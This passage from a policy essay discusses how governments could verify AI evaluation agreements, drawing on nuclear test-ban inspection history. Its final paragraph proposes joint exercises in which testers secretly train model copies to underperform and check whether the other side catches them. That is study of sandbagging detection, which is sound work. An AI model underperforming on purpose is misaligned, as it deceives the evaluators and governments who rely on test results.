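To guard against the kind of score tampering that happened at Doing Business, the testing computers could send each model's answers and marks to both governments at the same time. If an official later altered a score, it would no longer match those copies, and the official would have to explain why. This works only if developers accept that a rival government will see their models' answers, which could be sensitive on tests of hacking or weapons design. For those tests, the secretariat might send the marks with sealed copies of the answers, which the review panel could open in a dispute.

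Even with good procedures, the parties would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a scientific finding. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

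Daley also describes a cycle that applies to AI. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other side then demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. Public rankings largely avoid this because they use models that developers have already chosen to expose. Embedded evaluators can learn much more, but they also see the training methods that companies and governments most want to protect. The parties might therefore begin with public scores and ask for inside access only when those scores and other evidence raised a question that the developer couldn't answer from its records. Secret projects that never appeared in a ranking would need separate monitoring from the start.

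Some of the technical work could begin before any agreement. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI moves too fast for that timetable and proposes short, repeated exercises, which could be unofficial at first. American and Chinese testers could start with an open-weight model that both can download. Each side could secretly train some copies to underperform, exchange copies with the other side, and see how many of the altered ones the other side caught.
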